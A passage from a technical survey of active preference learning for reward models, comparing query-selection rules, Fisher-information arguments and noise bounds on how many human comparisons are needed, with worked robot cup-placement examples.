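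Their remedy is to choose pairs at random from the latest trajectories only. In most tasks they kept the last 10, where the standard setup kept 100. They also take half of the policy's training data from these recent trajectories, so that the policy learns most where the reward is most accurate. An error bound gives the reasoning:

error in the policy's estimated value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

In this bound, ε is the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the policy visits, γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to an immediate one, and α is the error from imperfect training. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies ε by 100. Reward errors on other states and actions don't appear in the bound.

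Hu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE, a widely used learner, and SURF, an extension of it. Both picked pairs by ensemble disagreement. In a walking task with 100 simulated answers, PEBBLE scored 389, SURF 611 and the new method 803, while training on the true reward gave 949. The new method had the highest average in all 15 combinations of task and number of answers, but some leads were uncertain. In a drawer-opening task, it succeeded 65% of the time and PEBBLE 58%, with a standard deviation of over 40 points across runs. Part of the gain comes from reusing each answer, which the method does by cutting the clips into many shorter ones. But changing only how PEBBLE chose pairs still clearly improved results in the three locomotion tasks where they tested this.

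The bound concerns the value of the current policy, and recent behaviour may not point to a better one. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the pairs from the full history, performance fell. But that history consists of the robot's own earlier attempts, so the result is little evidence about questions on promising behaviour the robot has never tried. The misalignment also doesn't arise for learners that train only on fresh behaviour and draw their questions from it.

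### Identifying the best policy

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, revised for a 2026 conference, start from the same goal but don't score pairs at all. They study best-policy identification, where only the regret of the final policy counts and the robot may behave badly while it learns. The learner knows neither the reward nor how the world responds to its actions, and it keeps a belief about both. Each round has four steps:

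1. The learner draws two complete candidates from its belief, each with a reward and a model of the world.
2. It computes the best policy for each candidate.
3. It runs each policy once and shows the person the two trajectories.
4. It updates both beliefs.

At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and world.

The learner can begin with a set of older comparisons from an imperfect rater. Two numbers describe this rater: one for how consistently they choose, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and one for how close their own weights are to the true ones. With S states, A actions, H steps per trajectory and K rounds of questions, the regret shrinks at least as fast as

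√( S² A H³ / K )

up to constants and logarithms, so halving this bound takes four times as many answers. Good older comparisons lower it further. As a worst-case guarantee it is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret can never exceed H, and without older comparisons the expression only falls below H after S²AH rounds. That is 1,440 answers for a problem with 6 states, 2 actions and 20 steps.

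In simulations of two small control problems, Agnihotri and colleagues report that their method had lower regret than two earlier ones, though one of those was at a disadvantage because it started without the older comparisons. In a test on generating images from text prompts, their method also earned a higher final reward than the other earlier method. They did not compare it with maximum regret, information gain, or the method of Lindner and colleagues. They argue that actively choosing questions to learn a reward is infeasible in practice because companies collect preferences in fixed batches, but their own algorithm needs a new answer after every round.

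Drawing both candidates at random can also waste questions. For the blocked tray, two random thresholds lead to the same action 53% of the time, and the person would then compare two identical behaviours.

### Planning costs and changed tasks

Most of these rules need a planner that finds the best behaviour for any candidate reward. This is manageable with a few hundred short driving trajectories, although Wilde and colleagues note that their optimiser sometimes returned poor solutions. It takes much more computing when each candidate needs its own reinforcement learning run. In the corridor experiments of Lindner and colleagues, their method took about 40 hours, while the simpler rules took 2 to 3. Training the candidate policies once, at the start, cut this to 10 or 20 hours but raised the swimming robot's regret from 2.4 to 7.6, which was still lower than with the simpler rules. Lindner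 and colleagues recommend their method where answers cost more than computing.

Some alternatives need less computation. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library of selection rules, replaces the planner with a search through a fixed set of trajectories. Ellis and colleagues' rule needs no planner with the versions of f they tested, but it needs trajectories or questions that represent the intended use. Hu and colleagues' method needs the least computation, because it uses the one policy the robot is already training.

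A reward learned for one task may also fail on the next. Wilde and colleagues tested this by moving the other car in the driving task. Regret in the original scenario correlated strongly with regret in the new ones (0.92), while error in the weights correlated only weakly (0.28). In the building, neither measure predicted regret in new scenarios. Each weight there applied to one area, so learning the weights along one route gave little information about the areas on another. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and suggest choosing questions for a range of environments.

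The blocked tray shows the trade-off. Suppose someone moves the jug after the first answer, and the closest free spot is now at 6 cm. The learner's expected regret on the new task is 0.125 if it asked about 10 cm, but 0.063 if it asked about 8 cm, the question with the highest information gain. If the next free spot is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 16 cm, 8 cm is also the best first question for reducing regret.

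## Whether comparisons near a goal boundary sharpen the reward

For the blocked tray, the best question concerned a cup at 10 cm, exactly where the robot's decision changes. A common, more general piece of advice is to ask people about close calls, because those are what a learned reward gets wrong. Whether this is good advice depends on what "close" means. Two outcomes can look alike, they can be almost equally good, or two reward functions can lie just either side of a change in the robot's behaviour. At a success boundary, closeness in one of these senses does not imply closeness in the others.

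### Three different boundaries

- The success boundary lies among outcomes. If θ is really 9 cm, it is a circle of radius 9 cm around the tray's centre. A cup at 8.9 cm succeeds and a cup at 9.1 cm fails.
- The zero-margin surface lies among pairs, and it contains every query whose two trajectories earn the same reward. Under the robot arm's true weights of (0.6, 0.8), a trajectory that is 4 units smoother than another but has 3 units less clearance earns exactly the same, so that pair is on the surface.
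- The decision surface lies among reward functions, and a different behaviour is best on each side of it. For the arm that could follow only two trajectories, it was at an angle of 50° in the space of weights. For the blocked tray, it is at θ = 10 cm.

When the reward is linear, the zero-margin surface is a plane, and a random pair almost never lies exactly on it. Under a pass-or-fail reward, as with volume removal, ties can make up much of the pool. With θ at 9 cm, 51% of random pairs of cups are tied. A rule that favors small margins can choose any of these pairs, each of which contains either two successes or two failures.

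The decision surface can also be missing altogether, as it is for a robot that can always reach the centre of the tray.

### Pairs that straddle the success boundary

Suppose again that θ is 9 cm and that the person has a reliable "about equal" button. Four queries show how position and reward differ:

| Cups at | Margin | Answer | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 and 9.1 cm | 1 | Inner cup | θ is between 8.9 and 9.1 cm |
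| 4.9 and 5.1 cm | 0 | About equal | θ is not between 4.9 and 5.1 cm |
| 2 and 8 cm | 0 | About equal | θ is not between 2 and 8 cm |
| 0 and 9.1 cm | 1 | Inner cup | θ is below 9.1 cm |

Comparing the cups at 8.9 and 9.1 cm locates the boundary to within 2 mm. Their positions are almost the same, but the margin between them is the largest this reward allows, so the person can answer easily. The cups at 4.9 and 5.1 cm are just as close together, but both succeed, and the answer rules out only 2 mm of the range.

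A close pair is a poor first comparison, though. Under the uniform starting belief, two cups 2 mm apart have only a 1.25% chance of straddling the boundary, so comparing them gives an expected 0.1 bits of information, while comparing the central cup with one at 8 cm gives a full bit. The learner does better to start with a wide pair and then close in on the boundary. Under a strict pass-or-fail reward, the two cups never need to be close together, because the inner cup can be anywhere the learner already knows is a success.

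Comparing cups that are close together helps when people care about more than success. Suppose success adds 5 to the person's reward and each centimetre from the centre subtracts 0.2. The learner knows both figures, knows that a cup at 8 cm succeeds, and gives a cup at 9 cm an even chance of failing. The person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, without an "about equal" button. If the 9 cm cup is compared with a central cup, the person picks the central one 99.9% of the time if the 9 cm cup fails and 86% of the time if it succeeds, so the answer gives the learner 0.07 bits on average. If it is compared with the 8 cm cup instead, the person picks the 8 cm cup 99% of the time if the 9 cm cup fails and 55% of the time if it succeeds, and the answer gives 0.25 bits. The preference for central cups has little effect on the closer comparison, so the answer mostly reflects whether the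 9 cm cup succeeds.

### The argument for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue for asking about pairs with small reward differences, because those preferences are the most ambiguous. Their advice concerns the zero-margin surface, where both options have equal reward, and it relies on several premises that can each fail independently.

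It assumes that ordering mistakes occur at small margins. This is right for a linear reward, because if the learned weights differ from the true ones by e, the learned margin of a pair is wrong by e · ψ, which can reverse the order only if the true margin is smaller than that. With a success threshold, however, the learned reward can be wrong about pairs with the largest margins when a trajectory ends near the boundary. For example, if the learner puts θ at 11 cm when it is really 9 cm, it treats a cup at 10 cm as equal to a central one, although the true margin between them is 1.

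The argument also assumes that the person picks the better trajectory at least slightly more often than the worse one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better trajectory 52.5% of the time when the margin is 0.1, and the learner can detect that preference with enough answers. But if the difference is too small to notice, the person picks each one half the time and the learner gains nothing from the answers. A slight bias towards an irrelevant feature could do more harm. If people prefer brighter clips by a few percentage points and the worse clip is brighter, more answers will only make the learner more confident in the wrong order.

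Getting near-ties right matters if the aim is to rank every pair correctly, but much less if the robot only needs to behave well. A robot that picks the worse of two trajectories loses at most the difference in reward between them, so a mistake at a margin of 0.1 loses at most 0.1.

The remaining premise, that the learner can infer something about the weights from the answer to a near-tie, holds for only some near-ties.

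### The Fisher information of a comparison

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down unknown parameters when the estimate is already close to the truth. The more of it the answers contain in total, the smaller the variance that an unbiased estimate can reach. Stanford's lecture notes give the formula for one comparison under a linear reward and the Bradley-Terry model:

information = p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

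Here p is the probability that the person picks A, and ψψᵀ is the outer product of the feature difference with itself, a table whose entry in row i and column j is ψᵢψⱼ. Along the direction of ψ, the information comes to p(1 − p)|ψ|². The factor p(1 − p) is highest at a tie, where it is 0.25, but it multiplies the squared size of the feature difference. Three pairs for the robot arm show how much this matters:

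| Pair | ψ | Margin | p(1 − p) | Information along ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical trajectories | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | 0.250 | 0.0025 |
| Different trajectories that tie | (4, −3) | 0 | 0.250 | 6.25 |
| Different trajectories, one clearly better | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The first two pairs are both near-ties, but the pair of different trajectories gives 2,500 times as much information as the pair of nearly identical ones. When the trajectories differ, the person weighs 4 units of smoothness against 3 units of clearance, and a small change in the weights would change which trajectory they prefer. Nearly identical trajectories stay nearly tied under any weights.

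The tie also gives the most useful kind of information. Its ψ is perpendicular to the true weights, so the answer gives information only about the weights' direction, which determines how the learner ranks trajectories. The pair with a clear winner has a ψ parallel to the true weights, so its answer gives information only about their length, which represents how consistently the person chooses.

If the reward has a single feature, the margin is proportional to the feature difference, so the learner can't find a question with a large difference and a small margin. With a weight of 1, the information is p(1 − p) times the square of the margin. It is 0 for a tie, rises to 0.44 at a margin of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at a margin of 5. The best question therefore has a moderate margin, and the person answers it as expected about 92% of the time.

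A success boundary behaves much like the single-feature case. The strict pass-or-fail reward jumps at θ, so Fisher information doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to a smoothed version. Let a cup at distance x earn 4 / (1 + exp(x − θ)), which falls from nearly 4 to nearly 0 over a few centimetres around θ. The rate at which the margin changes with θ now takes the place of ψ:

information about θ = p(1 − p) × (change in margin per cm of θ)²

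With θ at 8 cm and a central cup in every pair, the values are:

| Distance x of the outer cup | Chance of picking the central cup | p(1 − p) | Change in margin per cm of θ | Information about θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 cm | 52% | 0.250 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 7 cm | 75% | 0.190 | 0.79 | 0.117 |
| 8 cm | 88% | 0.105 | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| 9 cm | 95% | 0.048 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
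| 12 cm | 98% | 0.019 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |

The query at 4 cm is a near-tie between two cups 4 cm apart, but it gives about a hundredth of the information available at 7 cm. Both cups are clear successes, so moving θ slightly would barely change their rewards. The information peaks at about 7.4 cm, just inside the boundary, where the margin is 1.4. To find this boundary, a learner should therefore use queries close to it, even though those pairs don't have the smallest margins.

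Fisher information also helps to reconcile this with the earlier preference for easy questions. If the belief is a Gaussian with covariance Σ, one answer reduces its entropy by about

½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) ψᵀΣψ) bits

Apart from the constant factor, this is the formula for D-optimal design in Stanford's notes, a classical rule that shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. While the belief is wide, maximizing information gain can select pairs for which the candidates give large margins of opposite sign, and these are easy for the person to answer. As the belief narrows, the candidates come to largely agree on every large margin, so the best remaining questions have large feature differences but fairly small margins, which makes them harder to answer.

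### Wide uncertainty and an unsettled sign

D-optimal design measures how uncertain the learner is about the weights. Zhao and Jun object that this ignores whether the uncertainty could change the order of any pair. In their setup, the learner must put every pair in a fixed pool in the right order with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few answers as possible. For each pair, the learner has an estimated margin ŵ · ψ and a confidence interval that extends D(ψ) on either side. If the interval excludes zero, the order is settled, however wide the interval is.

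Their practical rule picks the pair with the highest

score = D(ψ) − |ŵ · ψ|

This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. Suppose the pool contains three pairs:

| Estimated margin | D(ψ) | Confidence interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

A rule based only on interval width would select the pair with an estimated margin of 2.0, although its order is already settled. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the smallest estimated margin, would select the pair at 0.05. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the pair at 0.2, whose order is furthest from settled. Their rule therefore favours unsettled pairs, and it favours near-ties only if their intervals are wide enough.

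To show how much this can save, they construct a pool of d pairs in which each pair differs in one feature only, by one unit. The true weights are all 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The number of answers needed to settle a pair grows with 1 over its squared margin, so the last pair needs about 1/ε² answers and each of the others needs a constant number. A rule based on width asks about all the pairs equally often until the last one is settled. The totals, leaving out constants and logarithms, are

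width alone: d/ε²

width minus estimated margin: d + 1/ε²

For 20 features and ε = 0.1, these come to 2,000 and 120. The ratio is more meaningful than the totals because the constants are large. With the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of failure, the near-tie alone takes about 63,000 answers. The saving can't exceed a factor of roughly d. It comes entirely from no longer asking about settled pairs, since both rules use the same number of answers on the near-tie. If the person would accept an error of 0.1 in reward, the learner could leave the near-tie unsettled and save far more answers.

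### Guarantees and a lower bound

Zhao and Jun prove their main guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm than the practical rule. After a warm-up, it works in rounds. In each round it calculates how to divide the next questions among the pairs, collects the answers, and drops the pairs whose order is settled. At the end it asks all the questions from the rounds again and fits the reward to the new answers, because the confidence interval is valid only if the answers used in the fit did not influence the choice of questions. The practical rule skips this last step, so its intervals aren't strictly guaranteed to be valid.

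The main term in the number of answers is

ρ* = min over divisions of the answers, max over pairs, of (variance of the estimated margin) / (true margin)²

where the variance is the value for one answer's worth of information. A pair makes the problem hard if its margin is small compared with how precisely the learner can estimate it. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case and did not depend on the margins in the pool.

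They also prove that no method can do much better on this term. Any method that achieves the goal needs, on average, at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) × T answers, where

T = min over divisions of the answers, max over wrong weights, of 1 / (average evidence per answer against those weights)

"Wrong weights" are those that reverse at least one pair, and a learner can't reliably determine the order until it has ruled them all out. The evidence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how quickly data show that a hypothesis is false. If no margin exceeds 1, T is at least 1.6 ρ*, so the upper and lower bounds have nearly the same main term. If margins go up to 5, the proof only gives T ≥ 0.05 ρ*, which leaves a much larger gap between the bounds.

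The upper bound has other terms that can dominate. For the pool of 100 pairs and 15 features in the paper's simulation, the warm-up formula gives about six million answers at δ = 0.05, while the tested version uses 75. The theory explains which pairs are difficult but doesn't predict how many answers the tested version needs.

### What happened in the experiments

That simulation has 60 easy pairs and 40 hard pairs. The easy pairs have feature differences of length 1 and margins between 0.61 and 1.00, and each difference has its own random component at right angles to the true weights. The hard pairs have differences of length 0.15 and margins of about 0.045 to 0.09, and their differences all share one such component. Zhao and Jun compared the more elaborate algorithm with random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other rules over 50 runs, counting the pairs whose estimated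 margin exceeded its estimated uncertainty.

Their algorithm settled the most pairs after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than every other method because it concentrated on the hard pairs. It learned about the one direction they share but left the intervals of many easy pairs wide. An answer to a hard pair gives at most 0.006 in Fisher information, compared with about 0.21 for a typical easy pair. The trajectories in a hard pair are nearly identical as well as nearly tied, and a rule based only on the margin doesn't account for how little information such pairs give.

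The number of settled orders doesn't measure whether those orders are correct, and it closely matches the algorithm's objective. The design also requires over a hundred answers per pair with independent errors. One person who sees the same two clips a hundred times will mostly repeat the first answer, so a real study would need many people who share preferences.

Zhao and Jun tested the practical rule on recorded human choices between chatbot replies from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. A frozen language model turned each reply into features, and the learner fitted a linear reward to them in batches of 50 answers. Rewards learned with the rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those learned with any of the five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early, then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling improved slowly at first but eventually came close to the new rule's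 accuracy. This fits the formula, which combines a measure of width with a measure of margin. Zhao and Jun attribute the levelling off to D-optimal design not using the answers, although the version they describe weights each pair by p(1 − p) under the current estimate, which depends on the answers.

They then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The new rule scored higher than every alternative at all three numbers of answers, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than its lead over most others, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. These results are encouraging for chatbot replies, but they are averages over whole datasets and don't show whether the improvement came from near-ties.

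### The case for moderate differences

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start from the same Fisher information. They recommend pairs that cover a wide range of feature differences but differ only moderately in reward, so that the answers aren't obvious in advance. In their example, a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's ability.

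For a feature difference of a given size, the formula scores a tie highest, so this result need not conflict with Zhao and Jun. A moderate margin is best only when the learner can't increase the feature difference without also increasing the margin, as with a single feature or the smoothed cup. With many features, some pairs differ a lot and still tie, and D-optimal design scores those pairs highly.

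Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The rules included uncertainty sampling and its opposite, which picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Two rules from classical experimental design, applied to the final layer of the reward network, gave the best and most stable results. Labelling also became more efficient when people could compare replies to different prompts. One likely reason is that such pairs differ in more features, though it is less clear that people can judge them well.

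The practical difference is that D-optimal design keeps improving its estimates of all the weights, including those that no longer affect the order of any pair, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule moves on once the order is settled. Moving on early is a disadvantage when the learner needs accurate differences in reward, for example to decide whether a gamble is worthwhile.

### People may not answer as the model assumes

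In all of these calculations, a person's reliability depends only on the margin. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume instead that people give unreliable answers both when two options are nearly identical and when they are very dissimilar. Their method, Info-Synth, represents the options and the person's ideal as points in space, and the person prefers the closer option. In the usual version of this model, the chance of picking the closer option depends on the difference between the two squared distances. Info-Synth adds noise that grows with distance:

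P(person picks A) = σ( (b² − a²) / (σ₀ √(a⁴ + b⁴)) )

Here a and b are the distances of the two options from the ideal, σ is the logistic function, and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. Suppose the ideal is one unit from the midpoint between the options, in the direction of A, and σ₀ is 0.25:

| Distance between A and B | Chance of picking A, usual model | Chance of picking A, Info-Synth |
|---|---|---|
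| 0.2 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 75% |

Under the usual response model, information gain is highest when the two options are as far apart as possible. Info-Synth centres the pair on its best estimate of the ideal, spreads the options in the direction where that estimate is most uncertain, and places them a moderate distance apart. It still selects pairs by information gain, but with a different response model, so it doesn't avoid unsettled pairs.

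The claim about dissimilar options applies only to pairs like the one in the last row of the table, where both options are far from the ideal, at 9 and 11 units. If A were at the ideal, the person would pick it 98% of the time however far away B was. So even in this model, the person would easily choose between a cup at the centre of the tray and a cup on the floor.

Nadagouda and colleagues assert how people behave without measuring it. Their simulated people answer according to the new model, which favours Info-Synth because it was designed for that model and the main competing method was designed for a different one. The two methods performed about equally well with very little noise, and Info-Synth was clearly better only with more. On recorded choices between text summaries, tested separately for three people, Info-Synth roughly matched a slower search through all the pairs. It also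 tuned a simulated wheeled robot to follow a path more closely than that search or random questions did, though in some cases the search was almost as good.

Older evidence from image search supports this concern. Users of *WhittleSearch* (2015) described how the picture they wanted differed from those on the screen. They were more certain of their responses when they chose the comparison themselves than when the system chose it, probably because they picked obvious differences. The system's questions also led to worse search results, which the paper attributes to this uncertainty. In the one search where all five people agreed on every answer, the system's questions worked better. Image search is very different from judging robot motion, but these results show that questions chosen to be informative can lose their advantage when people aren't sure of the answers.

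### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the difference between these methods comes from their objectives. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, so they have to settle near-ties. Shen and colleagues want precise weights, and Nadagouda and colleagues want a precise estimate of the person's ideal, so both prefer comparisons whose answers would narrow the estimate most. A learner meant to produce good behaviour can ignore a near-tie unless confusing the two options would lead to a larger loss elsewhere. If the response model were the same and the belief already narrow, D-optimal design and Zhao and Jun's rule would often choose similar pairs until most pairs had been ordered.

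Changing the objective can't resolve the disagreement about how people answer these comparisons. A tie between two very different trajectories is among the best questions available if people notice small differences in reward and consistently lean towards the better option, but among the worst if they find such trade-offs confusing and answer at random. An experiment could settle this by varying the feature difference while keeping the margin fixed and measuring how consistently people answer, but none of these papers reports one.

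None of these studies measures accuracy at a success boundary either. Zhao and Jun count correctly predicted choices, settled pairs and the quality of selected replies, while Nadagouda and colleagues measure errors in the estimated ideal, correctly predicted choices and how closely the robot follows its path. Zhou and Biyik's robot-arm recordings come closest, since every query paired a success with a failure, but their test didn't measure how near either attempt was to the boundary. A direct test would place outcomes at known distances on both sides of the boundary and track how far the learned boundary is from the true one after each answer. Until someone runs that test, the case for comparing outcomes on opposite sides of a success boundary rests on calculations like those for the cup and on the assumption that people can recognise a failure.

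## How many answers a given precision takes

In the cup example, θ could initially be anywhere between 0 and 16 cm. Narrowing it to 1 cm means picking one of 16 equal ranges, which takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With a reliable "about equal" button, each answer can give a full bit, so four answers are enough. The learner asks about 8 cm, then about the middle of the half that remains, and so on. A fifth answer narrows the range to half a centimetre, and eight answers in total narrow it to less than 1 mm.

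### Forced choices cost three times as much

Without the button, an answer gives much less than a bit, because the person flips a coin whenever both cups succeed or both fail. Let q be the probability, under the current belief, that exactly one of the two cups succeeds. The earlier formula for a central cup and one at distance x then applies to any two cups, with q in place of x/16:

information gain = H((1 + q)/2) − (1 − q)

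The gain is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when (1 + q)/(1 − q) = 4, or q = 0.6. The gain there is H(0.8) − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. Under the starting belief, the question at 9.6 cm has q = 0.6.

This limit holds for any pair of cups and at any stage, because the formula depends only on q. Gaining 4 bits therefore takes at least 4/0.322 = 12.4 answers on average, however cleverly the learner chooses. (Without the button it can never be certain, since a long run of central picks might all be coin flips. If it may name the wrong centimetre 5% of the time, the limit falls to about 11.)

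A crude strategy comes close to this. The learner halves the range as before, but repeats each question until the person picks the outer cup, which proves that the outer cup succeeds, or picks the central cup five times in a row. This takes about 14 answers on average and finds the right centimetre 94% of the time.

Choosing a better comparison avoids the extra answers. In the blocked-tray example, the robot could hand the cup to the person, which was worth 0.5. If the learner compares placing the cup at distance x with this handover, the person prefers the placement if it succeeds and the handover if it fails. There are no ties, so a forced choice gives a full bit and four answers are enough again. This works only if the pool contains a trajectory that the learner knows is better than a failure and worse than a success.

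### Noise that stays constant up to the boundary

People also make mistakes, and the number of answers depends heavily on whether they make more of them near the boundary. Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, analyse a learner that looks for a threshold on a line by asking for noisy yes-or-no labels. Comparing a placed cup with a handover gives exactly this kind of label. If P(x) is the probability that the person prefers the handover, they assume that near the threshold

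|P(x) − ½| is proportional to |x − θ|^(κ − 1)

With κ = 1, the right-hand side is constant, so the person is just as reliable 1 mm from the boundary as 5 cm from it, even if they are right only 75% of the time. With κ = 2, the amount by which their accuracy exceeds 50% shrinks in proportion to the distance from the boundary, reaching zero at θ.

For κ = 1, the learner can use a noisy version of bisection. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time:

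1. The learner asks about 8 cm, the median of its belief.
2. The person prefers the handover, which suggests that a cup at 8 cm fails. The learner multiplies its belief in every θ below 8 cm by 1.8 and in every θ above it by 0.2, so 90% of the belief now lies below 8 cm.
3. The new median is 4.4 cm, and the learner asks about that distance next.

Castro and Nowak note that this method works very well in practice but is hard to analyse. For a variant that asks only about points on a grid, they give a guarantee. If t is the spacing of the grid as a share of the whole range, c is how far the person's reliability lies above ½, and n is the number of answers, then

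probability of missing θ ≤ (1/t) × (½ + ½√(1 − 4c²))ⁿ

For a person who is right 90% of the time, the second factor is 0.8ⁿ. Finding the right centimetre out of 16 with 95% probability takes at most 26 answers, and each halving of the tolerance adds about three. For a person who is right 75% of the time, it takes at most 84 answers, and each halving adds ten. In both cases, the number of extra answers per halving stays the same however precise the learner already is.

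### Noise that grows towards the boundary

With κ = 2, each halving makes the questions harder to answer. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time about a cup 1 cm from the boundary and 55% of the time about a cup 0.5 cm from it. If the learner asks about one position repeatedly and takes the majority answer, it needs 65 answers to be right 95% of the time at 1 cm and 268 at 0.5 cm, about four times as many.

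Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, state the general rate. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of answers grows with 1/(tolerance)^(2κ − 2), which for κ = 2 means four times as many for each halving. Castro and Nowak prove that no method of choosing questions has a better rate, and they also give the best rate for questions spread at random. They measure error by excess risk, which gives less weight to mistakes near the boundary. Converted to the distance between the estimated and the true threshold, the costs are:

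| Reliability near the boundary | Halving the error with chosen questions | Halving the error with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (κ = 1) | A fixed number of extra answers | 2 times as many |
| Falls in proportion to distance (κ = 2) | 4 times as many | 8 times as many |
| Falls with the square of distance (κ = 3) | 16 times as many | 32 times as many |

At κ = 2, the difference between chosen and random questions is smaller for excess risk itself. Excess risk falls as 1/n with chosen questions, so halving it takes twice as many answers. It falls as 1/n^(2/3) with random ones, so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many.

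The last column assumes that the shape of the response curve is unknown. If the shape is known, as with the smoothed cup reward, every answer on the slope helps to locate θ. Halving the error then takes four times as many answers for both random and chosen questions, so choosing questions still reduces the number of answers needed, but only by a constant factor. In the cup example, the best question, at 7.4 cm, has a Fisher information of 0.131. A standard error of half a centimetre takes about 31 answers to it, and a quarter of a centimetre takes about 122.

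Castro and Nowak expect κ = 2 to be the most common case in practice, for a reason that applies even if the person never errs. If a camera measures the cup's position to within 3 mm, some cups recorded just inside the boundary will actually have failed. The answers then look unreliable close to θ, although the person judged every cup correctly. Bisection would need few answers until the tolerance approached 3 mm, and many more as it tightened further. A more accurate sensor might then reduce the number of answers needed by more than a better selection rule would.

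The grid method can be used only when the noise's behaviour is known, which is rare. Ramdas and Singh give a method that works without this knowledge. It divides the answers equally among several rounds. Each round asks random questions within the current range and fits a threshold to the answers. The next round uses a range half as wide, centred on that threshold. For any κ, this method matches the grid method's rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

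### When the boundary is a curve

Most goals involve more than one measurement. If a cup can tilt, the distance at which it fails may depend on the tilt, and θ is then a curve. Castro and Nowak search for the threshold along several parallel lines and interpolate between them. With ten tilts and four reliable answers for each, the learner needs 40 answers and still has to guess the boundary between those tilts.

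For a smooth curve in two dimensions, the excess risk at κ = 1 falls as 1/n² with chosen questions and as 1/n^(2/3) with random ones. Chosen questions are still far better, but each halving of the risk now multiplies the number of answers by 1.4, compared with 2.8 for random questions, whereas bisection adds only a fixed number of answers per halving. With five measurements and a rougher boundary, the factors are 16 and 32. These rates describe the hardest boundaries of each kind, so a learner that correctly assumes a simple shape, such as a circle, needs far fewer answers.

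### Ordering a near-tie

When the learner wants to know which of two trajectories is better, the margin between them determines the cost. Suppose it shows the same pair n times and goes by the majority. If the person picks the better trajectory with probability p, the share of such answers averages p and has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The majority is wrong if the share falls below ½. For this to happen only 5% of the time, ½ must lie 1.645 standard errors below p, which gives

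n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

Under the Bradley-Terry model, with 3 to 5 seconds for each answer, this gives:

| Margin | Chance of picking the better trajectory | Answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 10 | 30 to 50 seconds |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43 | 2 to 4 minutes |
| 0.2 | 55% | 270 | 14 to 23 minutes |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,080 | 54 to 90 minutes |

For small margins, the formula is close to 10.8 divided by the squared margin, so a margin ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many answers. Zhao and Jun's rates depend on the margin in the same way. If 10% of answers are random regardless of what the clips show, the number of answers in the last row rises to about 1,340.

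The margin is unknown at the start, so the learner can't yet distinguish a pair that needs a thousand answers from an exact tie, which no number of answers will settle.

### Using other pairs instead of repeats

The learner can often avoid the repeats, because answers about one pair also constrain the weights that determine the order of another. Suppose trajectory A is a sixth of a unit smoother than B and has the same clearance. With the robot arm's true weights of (0.6, 0.8), the margin is 0.1. A second pair also differs only in smoothness, but by ten times as much, so its margin is 1. The smoothness weight determines the order of both pairs, so 10 answers about the second pair replace 1,080 about the first.

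This doesn't work if the near-tie comes from a trade-off between large differences. Suppose A is now 4 units smoother than B but has 2.875 units less clearance, which again gives a margin of 0.1. A pair with the same trade-off at ten times the size would need trajectories that differ by 40 units of smoothness, and the robot may not be able to produce them. A ranks above B only if the ratio of the smoothness weight to the clearance weight is above 0.72. The true ratio is 0.75, so the learner has to measure it precisely. It can still replace the repeats with a thousand different trade-offs of similar size. That takes about as many answers, but they also help to order many other pairs.

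Both substitutions rely on the reward being linear. With a success boundary, by contrast, knowing that a cup at 2 cm succeeds and one at 14 cm fails doesn't tell us whether one at 9 cm succeeds. With a neural reward, how much an answer tells us about other pairs depends on how the network generalises.

### When repeating a question does not help

The near-tie calculation and the rates for noisy bisection both assume that errors in different answers are independent. Castro and Nowak state this as their first assumption. It is reasonable if the errors come from the person sometimes looking away or pressing the wrong key. If such slips make 10% of answers wrong, the majority of three answers to the same question is right 97% of the time.

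But a person who misjudges a pair because of the camera angle will probably misjudge it again. If any two of a person's answers to the same pair have a correlation of r, then n repeats are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,080 repeats are worth 9.9 independent answers, and no number of repeats is worth more than 10. That is enough to order a pair with a margin of 1, but far too few for a margin of 0.1.

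Asking several people makes the errors more independent. If ten people answer in parallel, as Biyik and colleagues suggest, 1,080 answers take 5 to 9 minutes, but the total human time stays the same. If their preferences differ, the group's answers show what most of them prefer, and collecting more won't reveal what one particular user wants.

### When to stop asking

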